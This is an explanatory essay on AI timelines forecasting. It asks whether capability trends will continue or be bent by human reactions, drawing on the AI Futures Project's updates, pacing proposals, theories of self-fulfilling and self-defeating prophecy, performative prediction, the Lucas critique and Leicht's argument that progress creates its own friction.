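# Will AI capability keep growing on trend, or will human reactions change its course?

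## The question and the terms it needs

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to estimate when machines will be able to do particular things, such as write software without human help or match the best human experts at all mental work. Most of them measure how fast AI systems have improved and extend that trend to a date. They assume that the causes of the trend will continue, and many of those causes are human decisions. Investors pay for the computers, companies decide what to build with them, and governments mostly let them. People may behave differently once AI is powerful enough to frighten them or make them rich. Forecasters disagree about whether they will, and about how much that would change the trend.

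The AI Futures Project, one of the best-known groups in the field, is the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Vice President JD Vance has read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On 16 August 2026, three of its forecasters, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), published new dates for AI milestones in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In an appendix, they acknowledged that they had never made clear whether they were predicting when milestones would actually arrive, or when they would arrive if no government stepped in to slow things down. Their supplementary materials implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, but they had hardly thought about them, and some had assumed there would be none. They decided that their forecasts would from then on describe a world that goes "as fast as is technically feasible".

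The dates were for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for code. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thinks the odds are even, was November 2027. Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The calculations left out Congress, voters and company boards, though a reader might take the dates as predictions about the world.

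A forecast of this kind is a ceteris paribus forecast (Latin for "other things equal"). It predicts what will happen if everything outside the trend stays as it is. An all-things-considered forecast predicts what will actually happen, including human reactions. The group's wording does not quite match either term. Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" means faster progress than today's, since companies already hold some models back for testing. The group's charts label the dates "all-things-considered", but in a narrower sense. Lifland moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data, but not for anything a government might do.

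Converting one kind of forecast into the other requires an estimate of how people will respond. Oscar gives an example in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) is a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Pacing means deliberately slowing development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, estimated a 19% chance that pacing would delay TED-AI by a year or more. Oscar then added the panel's full range of possible delays to the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown dates, which made the median date seven to nine months later.

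Two people can therefore agree on the first forecast and disagree on the second. Suppose both put an 80% chance on some milestone by the end of 2028 if nobody interferes. One thinks there is a 10% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date, and the other thinks there is a 60% chance. Their all-things-considered figures are 72% and 32% (0.8 × 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.4), and arguments about chips or algorithms won't close that gap. Members of the Swift panel differed by about this much. Asked how likely a one-year delay was to stretch into two, they gave answers from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about China.

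That calculation, like Oscar's, treats the two estimates as independent, which they probably aren't. The panellists who thought government-mandated pacing least likely tended to be those who expected powerful AI soonest, since a short timeline leaves a legislature little time to act.

A forecast that leaves out deliberate slowdowns can still help people make decisions, and Lifland and colleagues thought it more informative than guessing at the odds of various slowdowns. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that officials underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't tell them what their own choices would change. They want conditional forecasts, which give a separate date for each policy. The AI Futures Project likewise needs a baseline to show what its proposals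 would change. In July it had proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to 2040. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post called for an industry-wide pause. If the industry pauses and no such AI arrives in 2027, that won't make the forecast wrong, because it assumed no such slowdown.

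It can still be wrong on its own terms. The dates forecast in November were earlier than those forecast in August, and nobody had to change their view of politics to move them. They moved because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues converted that estimate to a 1.7-fold acceleration. Three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model runs had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

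### From money to capability

*Compute* is the amount of computation that goes into training, testing or running an AI system. Companies get it by filling data centres with specialised chips, which they buy with their own or their investors' money. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples and tasks it is given. Running more chips for longer provides more training compute, and more training compute has so far produced more capable models.

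The evidence for that last link is known as *scaling laws*. Originally, these described only how a language model's error in predicting text falls by a roughly fixed proportion each time compute grows by a fixed factor. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes them more broadly as predicting an exponential rise in general cognitive ability with computing power, and says more than a decade of evidence supports them. The step from lower prediction error to useful ability is an observed pattern that no theorem guarantees.

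Money is not the only input. Researchers also find better methods, which reach the same capability with less computation, and this is *algorithmic progress*. *Effective compute* combines the two by multiplication:

effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms

Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A company that trains with ten times the computation, using methods three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute. Any argument about slowing AI down has to consider both factors, because methods can keep improving under a limit on chips, although researchers need compute to find better ones. In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the institute Epoch AI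 calculates from many tests. Lifland and colleagues admit that the concept of effective compute is shaky, because a method's measured efficiency depends on which test is used to judge models equally capable. They also doubt that a single number for training compute can still represent a model's capability.

The *frontier* is the most capable AI at a given time, whether or not the public can use it.

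The chain continues past capability, because capable models earn money, and that revenue, along with the hope of more, pays for the next round of chips. By Lifland and colleagues' figures, the leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which is about what the frontier was gaining in a year when they wrote. Modellers often leave this loop out. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) assumes that compute grows by about 180% a year (2.8-fold) whatever AI does in the meantime, and defends this as reasonable over roughly two years, barring a market crash. This ceteris paribus assumption may well hold over two years, but over ten it depends on people choosing to keep paying for chips.

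### Two ways to read the trend

One camp trusts the trend line more than any explanation of why it will break. AI research went through two long periods when money and interest were scarce, the "AI winters" of the 1970s and of the years after 1987, yet a graph of computer chess strength shows no obvious trace of either. People who explain progress by listing its drivers can usually see each driver nearing a limit, but they cannot list the substitutes that many engineers with strong incentives will find, so they tend to err towards predicting a halt. Every exponential flattens eventually, but early data don't show when. A curve that is about to flatten looks just like one that will keep growing for decades, and small fluctuations in the data cause large swings in the estimated ceiling.

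This camp can add that politics is slow and may react too late to change AI's course. Amodei writes that Congress may need several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) expresses the other camp's view: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." Karpf argues that technologies develop towards money, and that regulation helps decide where the money is. More fundamentally, each new point on the capability graph exists because somebody looked at the last one and decided to pay for another. If the results start to alarm or disappoint people, those decisions change, and so does the trend. Somebody who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2009 would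 have been badly wrong for years, even though no law of nature had failed. Later arguments make this general idea more specific. They include Anton Leicht's "homeostatic progress", in which greater speed creates greater friction, and Stefan Schubert's "sleepwalk bias", the habit of underestimating how far people will act to avert a disaster they can see coming.

The steady trend in the chess record is good evidence that AI progress survives thin funding and technical dead ends, but much weaker evidence that it would survive deliberate resistance, because for most of that history hardly anyone had a reason to resist. Amodei similarly recalls that AI resembled the latest consumer app to people who looked only at what it could do at the time, and that few policymakers saw a reason to intervene. So the record holds few strong attempts to slow AI, rather than many that failed. The views of its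 builders have also shifted. By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

Even people who share that aim disagree about what is possible. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it, but he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a negotiated slowdown with China (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

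Reactions can also push capability above the trend. A striking result draws in investors and frightens competitors into spending more. Karpf describes a few companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and Amodei, who runs one of them, warns of a commercial "race to the bottom". Governments can respond in the same way. Amodei's case against a pause is partly that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a government persuaded by this will treat the same alarming test result as a reason to hurry. An argument for a slowdown therefore has to show both that people will react to AI and that their reactions will slow progress.

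### What a reaction can change

"Slowing AI down" can mean at least four things. A reaction may change the rate at which capability grows, lower the level of capability through a one-off delay, change the direction of progress, or change only what the public gets to use. A single policy may do more than one of these.

A change in the growth rate lasts as long as its cause, and the gap between the new path and the old trend keeps widening. Suppose the frontier gains 15 ECI points a year and some reaction cuts that to 10. The frontier would be 5 points below the old trend after one year and 25 points below after five. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a policy that would lower the rate. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the disclosures, and research on new capabilities would be capped at 15% of total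 compute, down from 64% in their worked example. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the phase in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

A one-off delay shifts the trend line to the right without changing its slope. If progress stops for four months and then resumes at 15 points a year, the frontier is 5 points below the old line one year later, and still 5 points below after five. Policies meant to change the rate can turn out to act more like a one-off delay. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before they use it in their own AI research, and he likens the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea using the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed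 superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait to which Anthropic has committed delayed it by 37. Both delays are longer than the waits, but they are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing might add, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Direction concerns which abilities improve. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) defines "capability restraint" as the ability both to steer AI development and to restrain it, and a society might manage to steer without much restraint. Larsen and Dean's plan would do some of each, since it moves compute from capabilities research to serving customers and to work such as safety research. A change of direction is easy to miss in a single average score, which can keep rising while one ability stalls, but it can greatly affect when AI reaches a given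 milestone. In ronbodkin's model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if AI improves as fast at judging what is really valuable in research as it does at judging which small experiments will work at scale. If the first kind of judgement, which is hard to measure and so hard to train, improves at a sixth of that speed, TED-AI arrives in February 2029.

Finally, a reaction may affect only what the public gets to use. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment (release and practical use), and both from the transformation of society that might follow. These stages can be decades apart. In the large survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116, though differences in how the survey framed its questions may account for part of that gap. A ban on releasing a model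 keeps it from customers while its makers go on using it. Anthropic's staff had its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. During those weeks, anyone judging progress by public products would have underestimated what the most capable models could do.

A rule's effect depends on which activity it restricts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) points out that a mandatory wait can block public release, use inside the company, or the training of the next version. If it blocks only release, AI can keep speeding up AI research inside the company, and the rule affects frontier development mainly by reducing revenue. Blocking internal use affects that research directly. The post does not propose blocking training, partly because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

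## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

Governments base rules on AI partly on forecasts about AI. A government that expects machines to match the best human experts within two years has more reason to demand safety tests than one that expects this in 2060. If the tests then slow development enough, the two-year forecast will be wrong partly because the government acted on it. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit, as the sociologist Merton (1948) pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*.

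### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

Merton's main example is an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors, and enough of them believe it to queue up for their money. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the rumour comes true and the bank collapses. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief true. He thought wars could start in the same way. Two governments become convinced that they will fight, each answers the other's moves with more weapons, and the stockpiles help cause the war. Fisher and Severini have made a related argument about the belief that AI is inevitable, and the chip industry's shared roadmaps may have worked similarly.

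A forecast can also change people's behaviour so much that it fails. Merton calls such a forecast a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote, and most writers now call it self-defeating. For example, warnings that population growth would cause mass starvation helped to spur the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely, according to Econlib, an economics reference site.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, uses the term more strictly, only for cases where a different belief would have led to a different outcome and at least some of the people involved don't see that their own belief caused the result. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, but they know this, so Biggs doesn't count it. AI growth looks more like the British roads than like Merton's bank, since most investors presumably understand that their own money helps produce the better models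 they expect. Understanding this doesn't make it easy to stop, though, just as a driver who knows why everyone keeps left would still crash if he alone switched sides.

Biggs also stresses how hard it is to prove that a belief caused an outcome. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the belief. For instance, doctors have given a painkiller secretly to some patients and openly to others, and measured how much more relief the second group felt. Nobody can rerun the past ten years of AI with investors who expected less, so claims that belief drives the trend rest on weaker evidence.

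### When a correct forecast exists

A forecaster can try to allow for people's reactions, but people will then react to the adjusted forecast, which will need adjusting again, and so on without end. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false.

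In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a correct public forecast can exist all the same. Simon was thinking of polls that sway voters, and Grunberg and Modigliani of price forecasts that sway the suppliers of a commodity. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that the chance of some dangerous AI system arriving by 2030 depends on the chance that forecasters announce:

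true chance = 0.8 − 0.6 × announced chance

If nobody is alarmed, the chance is 0.8. If forecasters announce 0.8, people take so many precautions that the true chance falls to 0.32. If they announce 0.32 instead, people are less alarmed and the true chance is about 0.61. Only a forecast of 0.5 is still correct once announced, because the true chance is 0.8 minus 0.6 times the announced chance, and 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

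A graph shows why this works more generally. The announced chance runs along the bottom and the true chance up the side, both from 0 to 1, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The response curve shows the true chance that results from each announced chance. It can't start below the diagonal or end above it, because a chance can't be less than 0 or more than 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to many quantities at once. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) states that a correct forecast exists if the quantities stay within limits and people respond continuously, so that a slightly different forecast produces a slightly different outcome.

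The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to mean that a forecaster, after a series of failed forecasts, eventually anticipates the public's reaction correctly. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but gives no method for finding it.

To find the correct forecast, the forecaster has to know the response curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. If half the audience ignores it, the 0.6 in the example becomes 0.3, announcing 0.5 produces 0.65, and the correct forecast is about 0.62. Palacio-Vera considers these requirements so strict that forecasters may never learn the correct forecast even where one exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved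 economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Continuity can also fail because many decisions have thresholds. Suppose a legislature will pass a law restricting AI if the announced chance exceeds 0.5, and the law would cut the true chance from 0.8 to 0.2. If forecasters announce 0.5 or less, the law doesn't pass and the true chance stays at 0.8, so their figure is too low. If they announce more than 0.5, the law passes and the true chance falls to 0.2, so their figure is too high. No announcement is correct, even if the forecasters understand the technology and the legislators perfectly.

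Perdomo shows that randomising can partly solve the problem in a case like this. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and announces either 0.5 or a number just above it. The law passes half the time, so the true chance averages 0.5, and the announcements average almost exactly the same. The forecasts are therefore right on average, even though each one is wrong because the true chance on any one occasion is either 0.8 or 0.2. Being right on average may be enough for a school that scores thousands of pupils and gives extra help to those below a cut-off, which is one of Perdomo's examples of a threshold. It doesn't help in forecasting the first arrival of some AI system, which happens only once.

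If people's reactions push the outcome toward the forecast rather than away from it, more than one forecast can be correct. Suppose investors fund an AI project only if the announced chance of success exceeds 0.5, and their money raises the true chance from 0.2 to 0.8. Then announcing 0.2 would be correct, and so would announcing 0.8. The forecaster would look well calibrated either way, and no one could tell from the record whether the forecaster foresaw the success or caused it.

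Whether a forecast fulfills or defeats itself depends on how people respond to one another. In Palacio-Vera's model, "trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, which makes their expectations self-fulfilling. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam, which makes their expectations self-defeating. An AI company that would slow down only if its rivals did is a tracker, while a campaigner who works harder on hearing that nobody else is doing anything is a hermit. When everyone is a tracker, a forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge. For example, a forecast that all the AI companies will race could come true simply because they all believe it.

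### Forecasting again after people react

AI forecasters revise their numbers every few months, and repeated revision can lead them to the correct forecast, as it does in the first example. A forecaster who starts at 0.8 and always announces the latest true chance moves to 0.32, then 0.61, 0.44 and 0.54. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, so the forecasts settle at 0.5.

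The forecasts settle because each extra point announced changes the true chance by less than a point. If each extra point instead lowered the true chance by 1.5 points, within limits of 0.05 and 0.95, and 0.5 were still the correct forecast, the forecasts would not settle. A forecaster who started at 0.6 and kept revising to match the new true chance would go to 0.35, then 0.73, then 0.16, and would soon alternate between 0.95 and 0.05 forever.

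Machine-learning researchers study this problem as *performative prediction*, a framework that Perdomo and three colleagues proposed in 2020. It covers any model whose predictions change the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) treats self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as examples. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from the same source whatever model people use, but in this framework the data depend on the model. A model is *performatively stable* if no alternative would have a lower error on the data that this model produces, so retraining on those data gives no reason to change it. In the first example, announcing 0.5 is stable.

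The 2020 paper also gave a condition under which repeated retraining converges on a stable model:

ε < γ / β

Here ε (epsilon) is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. γ (gamma) is how sharply the error curve bends around the best model, and β (beta) is how much a change in the data can change the curve's slope. If a forecaster announces a single number and uses squared error, γ and β are equal, and the condition reduces to ε < 1. This means that when the forecast changes by one unit, people's reactions must shift the outcome by less than one unit.

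Other methods converge under weaker conditions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a variant that slows retraining and prevents large jumps. In the unstable example above, a forecaster who moved only a third of the way towards each new figure would forecast 0.6, then 0.517, then 0.503. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for a broad class of learning methods, those whose average error is eventually no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight.

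A stable forecast can still be a poor one. Perdomo describes a case in which people react to a forecast by bringing the true chance of an event within 0.01 of the announced one. The true chance is 0.01 higher for announcements up to 0.5 and 0.01 lower for those above it. Always announcing about 0.5 is right on average, but it doesn't help anyone tell what will happen, because each event remains about as likely as not. Announcing 0 or 1 would be right 99 times in 100, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy would do best by pushing events to an extreme. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) found cases in which retraining leads to a stable model with the highest error of all, measured on the data each model produces.

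The convergence results also assume that people respond the same way over many rounds. The AI Futures Project publishes only a few updates a year, and the companies, the politics and the models may all change between updates.

### The Lucas critique

People can make a forecast wrong without hearing it, because they also respond to changes in policy. In the early 1970s, economists advised governments using large sets of equations fitted to past data. These models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such models could give no useful information about what a new policy would do. The equations summarise decisions by households and firms, and those decisions depend on what people expect. A new policy changes those expectations, so people decide differently and the old equations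 stop being accurate.

One of his examples concerns household spending. In the theory he used, people spend a fixed share of the long-run income they expect. They estimate that income from what they have received recently, and they give the latest figure more weight if past changes have tended to last. An economist who compares spending with income will find a steady relation between them. If the government then starts making large one-off payments, people learn that a rise in income may not last, and they spend less of it than before. Anyone who relies on the old relation will overestimate the effect of the next payment on spending.

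Lucas accepted that the models were good at short-term forecasting, but he thought this was largely because forecasters kept adjusting their equations after each run of errors. This method can track a slow drift with small errors each quarter and still be useless for forecasting the long run or the effects of a new policy. AI forecasters make similar adjustments, as when Lifland and colleagues moved their dates after METR published a single new estimate. Accurate forecasts a few months ahead would therefore be weak evidence that the trend would survive a licensing law or a collapse in investment.

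This critique applies more to some parts of the AI trend than to others. The same training run should produce much the same model whatever investors or voters believe, but their beliefs affect how soon anyone pays for it. So someone can trust scaling laws completely and still doubt a milestone date projected from a trend line. But Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so a trend may hold for a while after the conditions behind it change.

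### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters could overestimate or underestimate how much people will react to a threat. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert, 2016) argues that they more often underestimate it, at least for disasters, because they imagine that people will sleepwalk into them. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to act in time to avert a revolution. Others predicted environmental disasters, resource shortages and chaos from the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. Schubert thinks that most or all of these threats could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

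He suggests two main causes. First, it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will act to stop it. Second, forecasters confuse predictions, which are all-things-considered forecasts, with warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody acts. This confusion can be useful, because a warning that starts with "if no action is taken" is easy to ignore when everyone knows that somebody will act. In the first example above, 0.8 is an accurate warning and 0.5 is an accurate prediction. A forecaster who presents 0.8 as a prediction lowers the chance to 0.32, while an honest prediction would lower it only to 0.5. Forecasters therefore have a motive to exaggerate, at least for as long as people believe the forecasts.

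A reader of the post answered with disasters that people had failed to stop: the First World War, which diplomats had more than a month to prevent, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, the sinking of the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert replied that his claim was about expectations. People do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters, but on average they do so less often than others expect. He later added a list of circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely:

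- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- It is unclear beforehand whether it will happen, as with the financial crisis and "possibly AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across the board).
- Voters care more about immediate concerns, as with climate change.
- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way, as with the First World War and climate change.
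- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people thought.

AI fits this list rather well. It may advance faster than legislatures can respond, companies have models that the public hasn't seen, and any country that slows down has to worry about those that don't. Schubert's general argument is therefore less reassuring about AI than about a problem like Y2K, which had a known date and which each organisation could fix for itself.

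The evidence for the bias is also thin. Schubert picked his examples by hand, and another reader pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of warnings, which would be hard to collect. It's difficult, too, to tell a disaster that people averted from one that was never going to happen. But Schubert made only a modest claim. When a reader quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams' "law" that humanity always avoids the slow-moving disasters it sees coming, Schubert called his own point a "pro tanto" consideration, meaning one that supports a conclusion but may be outweighed by others. He also warned against treating it as a reason to relax, since optimistic predictions may defeat themselves too.

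Even if the bias is real, it concerns disasters, and people can avert a disaster without slowing the technology behind it. Programmers dealt with Y2K by fixing computers, and hardly anyone stopped using them. Safety research might likewise prevent an AI catastrophe while capability keeps growing on trend.

### Forecasts with the conditions attached

A later blog post, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, proposes that forecasters publish conditional forecasts, one for a world that doesn't respond and one for a world that does, as Sarma and colleagues also recommend. The post's main reason is that such forecasts can't defeat themselves, because each one states the response it assumes. It also suggests that some of the huge disagreement about AI risk comes from people assuming different responses without saying so. For example, one forecaster may assume strict regulation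 and another none.

A correct unconditional forecast exists wherever people's response varies continuously with the forecast, so, as one reader commented, the problem isn't really a paradox. But the forecaster still has to find that forecast. Conditional forecasts remove the need to guess which response will occur, but the forecaster still has to know what each response would do. Only one of the conditions will come true, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others.

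Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread, because governments don't act at random. Suppose that, without a law, AI would reach some milestone in 2028 if progress is fast and in 2034 if it is slow. The government passes a law only if progress is fast, and the law delays the milestone by two years. The milestone then arrives in 2030 with the law and in 2034 without it, so a careless reader would conclude that the law speeds AI up by four years. A legislator needs a forecast of what would happen if the government passed the law regardless of how fast AI was progressing.

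This mathematics doesn't determine how strongly people will react to a forecast, or in which direction. The same forecast may alarm legislators and excite investors. Suppose each percentage point in the announced chance lowers the true chance by 0.6 points through new laws and raises it by 0.5 points through new investment. If the true chance starts at 0.8, announcing 0.8 reduces it to 0.72, and an observer might conclude that forecasts hardly matter. If investors ran out of money, the same announcement would reduce the chance from 0.8 to 0.32. A steady trend may mean that nobody is reacting or that strong reactions cancel out, and forecasters have to study the reactions themselves to tell which.

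## Arguments that progress slows itself, and arguments that it does not

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht argued that people's reactions mostly slow AI progress, and slow it more the faster it goes. The title refers to homeostasis, the way a body keeps itself steady, as when sweating cools someone who is too hot. Leicht wrote the essay soon after *AI 2027* came out in 2025, and he took no position on that scenario's engineering. He argued that anyone who predicts very fast progress should also predict very strong friction, and that too few forecasters did.

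### Where the friction comes from

Some of the slowdown would come from inside the companies. A research group with a suddenly popular product needs people to run servers, design apps, handle legal problems and sell subscriptions, and then managers for those people. Leicht thinks such growth can ruin a research culture, especially when a company multiplies in size within a couple of years, as the leading developer does in *AI 2027*. He thinks progress still depends on that culture. When training ever larger models began to yield smaller gains, researchers kept progress on trend by letting models compute for longer before answering. He doesn't expect a nimbler rival to overtake a company that has slowed down, because the leaders hold contracts for scarce chips. He also doesn't expect a government takeover to make researchers more inventive.

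Leicht calls this the weakest of his frictions, and it is hard to measure. It may also shrink as AI improves, since AI could do much of the legal, administrative and support work that slows a growing company.

Compute is a more tangible constraint. Companies use the same chips to serve customers and to develop new models, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. Leicht thought earlier decisions had already largely determined how much compute would be available in 2027. If AI becomes much more useful in the meantime, customers will want more of that fixed supply, the price of renting chips will rise, and less compute will remain for research.

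Cheaper models only partly relieve the compute shortage. Leicht considers a case where the price of running AI falls threefold each year, but if an AI agent can work for twice as long and people use it twice as often, it needs four times the compute. Efficiency gains have also mostly come in models just below the best, while buyers in finance or the military will want the best one. A government could order companies to put development ahead of deployment, but Leicht doubts that it would. He argues that if an AI were good enough to make the US government intervene, the US armed forces would want to use it, particularly if China might stop developing and deploy what it has.

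Customer demand for compute probably slows development only temporarily. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and spends 50 on development. When demand surges, it moves 20 of those to paying customers, which leaves 30. If the company later uses the customers' money to double its total to 200 units, a 30% share gives development 60 units, more than it had originally. The slowdown lasts until the new chips and power stations are built, and after that the same demand speeds development up.

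Leicht's remaining friction is public backlash. He expects people to fear for their jobs, and to feel estranged when machines take over art, conversation and trades they are proud of. He expects politicians to then be able to win votes by opposing AI. Institutions can absorb slow change better than fast change. Weaving was mechanised suddenly, which led to violent uprisings, while farming was mechanised slowly enough for workers to move to the cities and find other jobs. But the power loom still spread despite the uprisings, so the comparison is weaker evidence that backlash slows technology than that fast change provokes it.

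### How much friction would slow progress

Leicht gives no equations. The following toy model isn't his, but it shows how much depends on how steeply friction rises with speed. Let *v* be the speed of progress and *d* the drive behind it, meaning the speed that money, talent and ideas would produce if nothing got in the way. Friction is subtracted from the drive:

v = d − friction

Suppose friction is proportional to speed, say 0.5v. Then v = d / 1.5, so a drive of 1 gives a speed of 0.67 and a drive of 2 gives 1.33. Doubling the drive still doubles the speed. Now suppose friction grows with the square of speed:

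v = d − 0.5v²

The solution is v = √(1 + 2d) − 1. Doubling the drive from 1 to 2 raises speed from 0.73 to 1.24, an increase of only 69%. Friction slows progress but doesn't stop it. To hold speed nearly constant, as a thermostat holds temperature, friction would have to rise far more steeply. If it grew with the tenth power of speed, the same doubling would raise speed only from 0.87 to 1.06.

Leicht ends his essay by recommending Amontons' first law, the rule that friction between two surfaces is proportional to the load pressing them together. Taken literally, this is the proportional case, in which friction does not steady progress. But his account of backlash suggests that friction rises more steeply than that, because he thinks people adapt to change up to a certain pace and resist violently beyond it.

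If AI takes over AI research, the drive in the model may keep growing. If friction rises as the square of speed, a drive that doubles every year eventually makes speed double every two years, so progress still accelerates without limit, though more slowly.

Friction may also arrive late, since laws and elections take time. Suppose each year's friction depends on the previous year's speed, and the drive jumps from 1 to 2. Speed then rises from 0.73 to 1.73 in the first year, falls to 0.5 in the second and rises to about 1.9 in the third. Real politics won't swing so regularly. But if the reaction lags, progress speeds up before the reaction takes hold, and AI may pass an important milestone during that time.

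### Ways around the friction

Leicht concedes that AI might escape these frictions, for example by doing the research itself, but he has two doubts about this. Many second-rank companies employ good software engineers and have made no major advances, so a shortage of engineers doesn't seem to be holding AI back. Past breakthroughs also mostly consisted of new ways to use more compute, so automated researchers would still have to wait for chips. He acknowledges that there are well-argued reasons to expect a software-driven explosion, and that anyone who accepts them may not find his model persuasive.

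His first doubt looks weaker now than it did in 2025. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate this autumn that AI had sped up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, which could not have happened if engineering labour hardly mattered. This evidence does not weaken his second doubt, because a shortage of chips could still prevent further gains after a one-off speedup of that size. Whether software improvements can keep leading to further improvements without more compute is a question for formal models.

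AI might instead ease the bottlenecks, for example by improving chip manufacturing or helping governments manage the transition for workers. Leicht finds this more plausible than AI escaping compute limits altogether, because it has precedents: early automation multiplied factory output, and modern bureaucracy and telecommunications multiplied what states could do. He thinks it would be hard and might take a long time, but that it is a likely reason his argument would fail, if it does.

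Companies could also develop their best models without releasing them. Customers then wouldn't compete for the chips, and the public would have less to react to. Leicht replies that investors won't allow it. Companies will soon ask them for sums equal to a sizeable part of a large country's GDP, and will have to show results in the real economy to get the money.

That is a good argument against total secrecy, but a company can sell last year's model to pay for this year's. It can also use a new model internally before releasing it, as Anthropic did for six weeks with Mythos Preview. Investors need little patience for a lag that short. A longer lag would shield the newest models from public reaction while the older ones kept earning money.

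Finally, people may adopt AI without waiting for institutions, as when someone generates a picture instead of going to a graphic designer. Leicht accepts this for small matters, but he expects people to want to go through a trusted institution when money or health is at stake, and institutions are slow to adopt AI.

### Competition and the race

Long before Leicht wrote, Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that friction would not stop AI. He predicted machines or enhanced humans with greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if they came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that they might be technically impossible, but thought that if they were possible they were certain to arrive, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage,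 so "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first".

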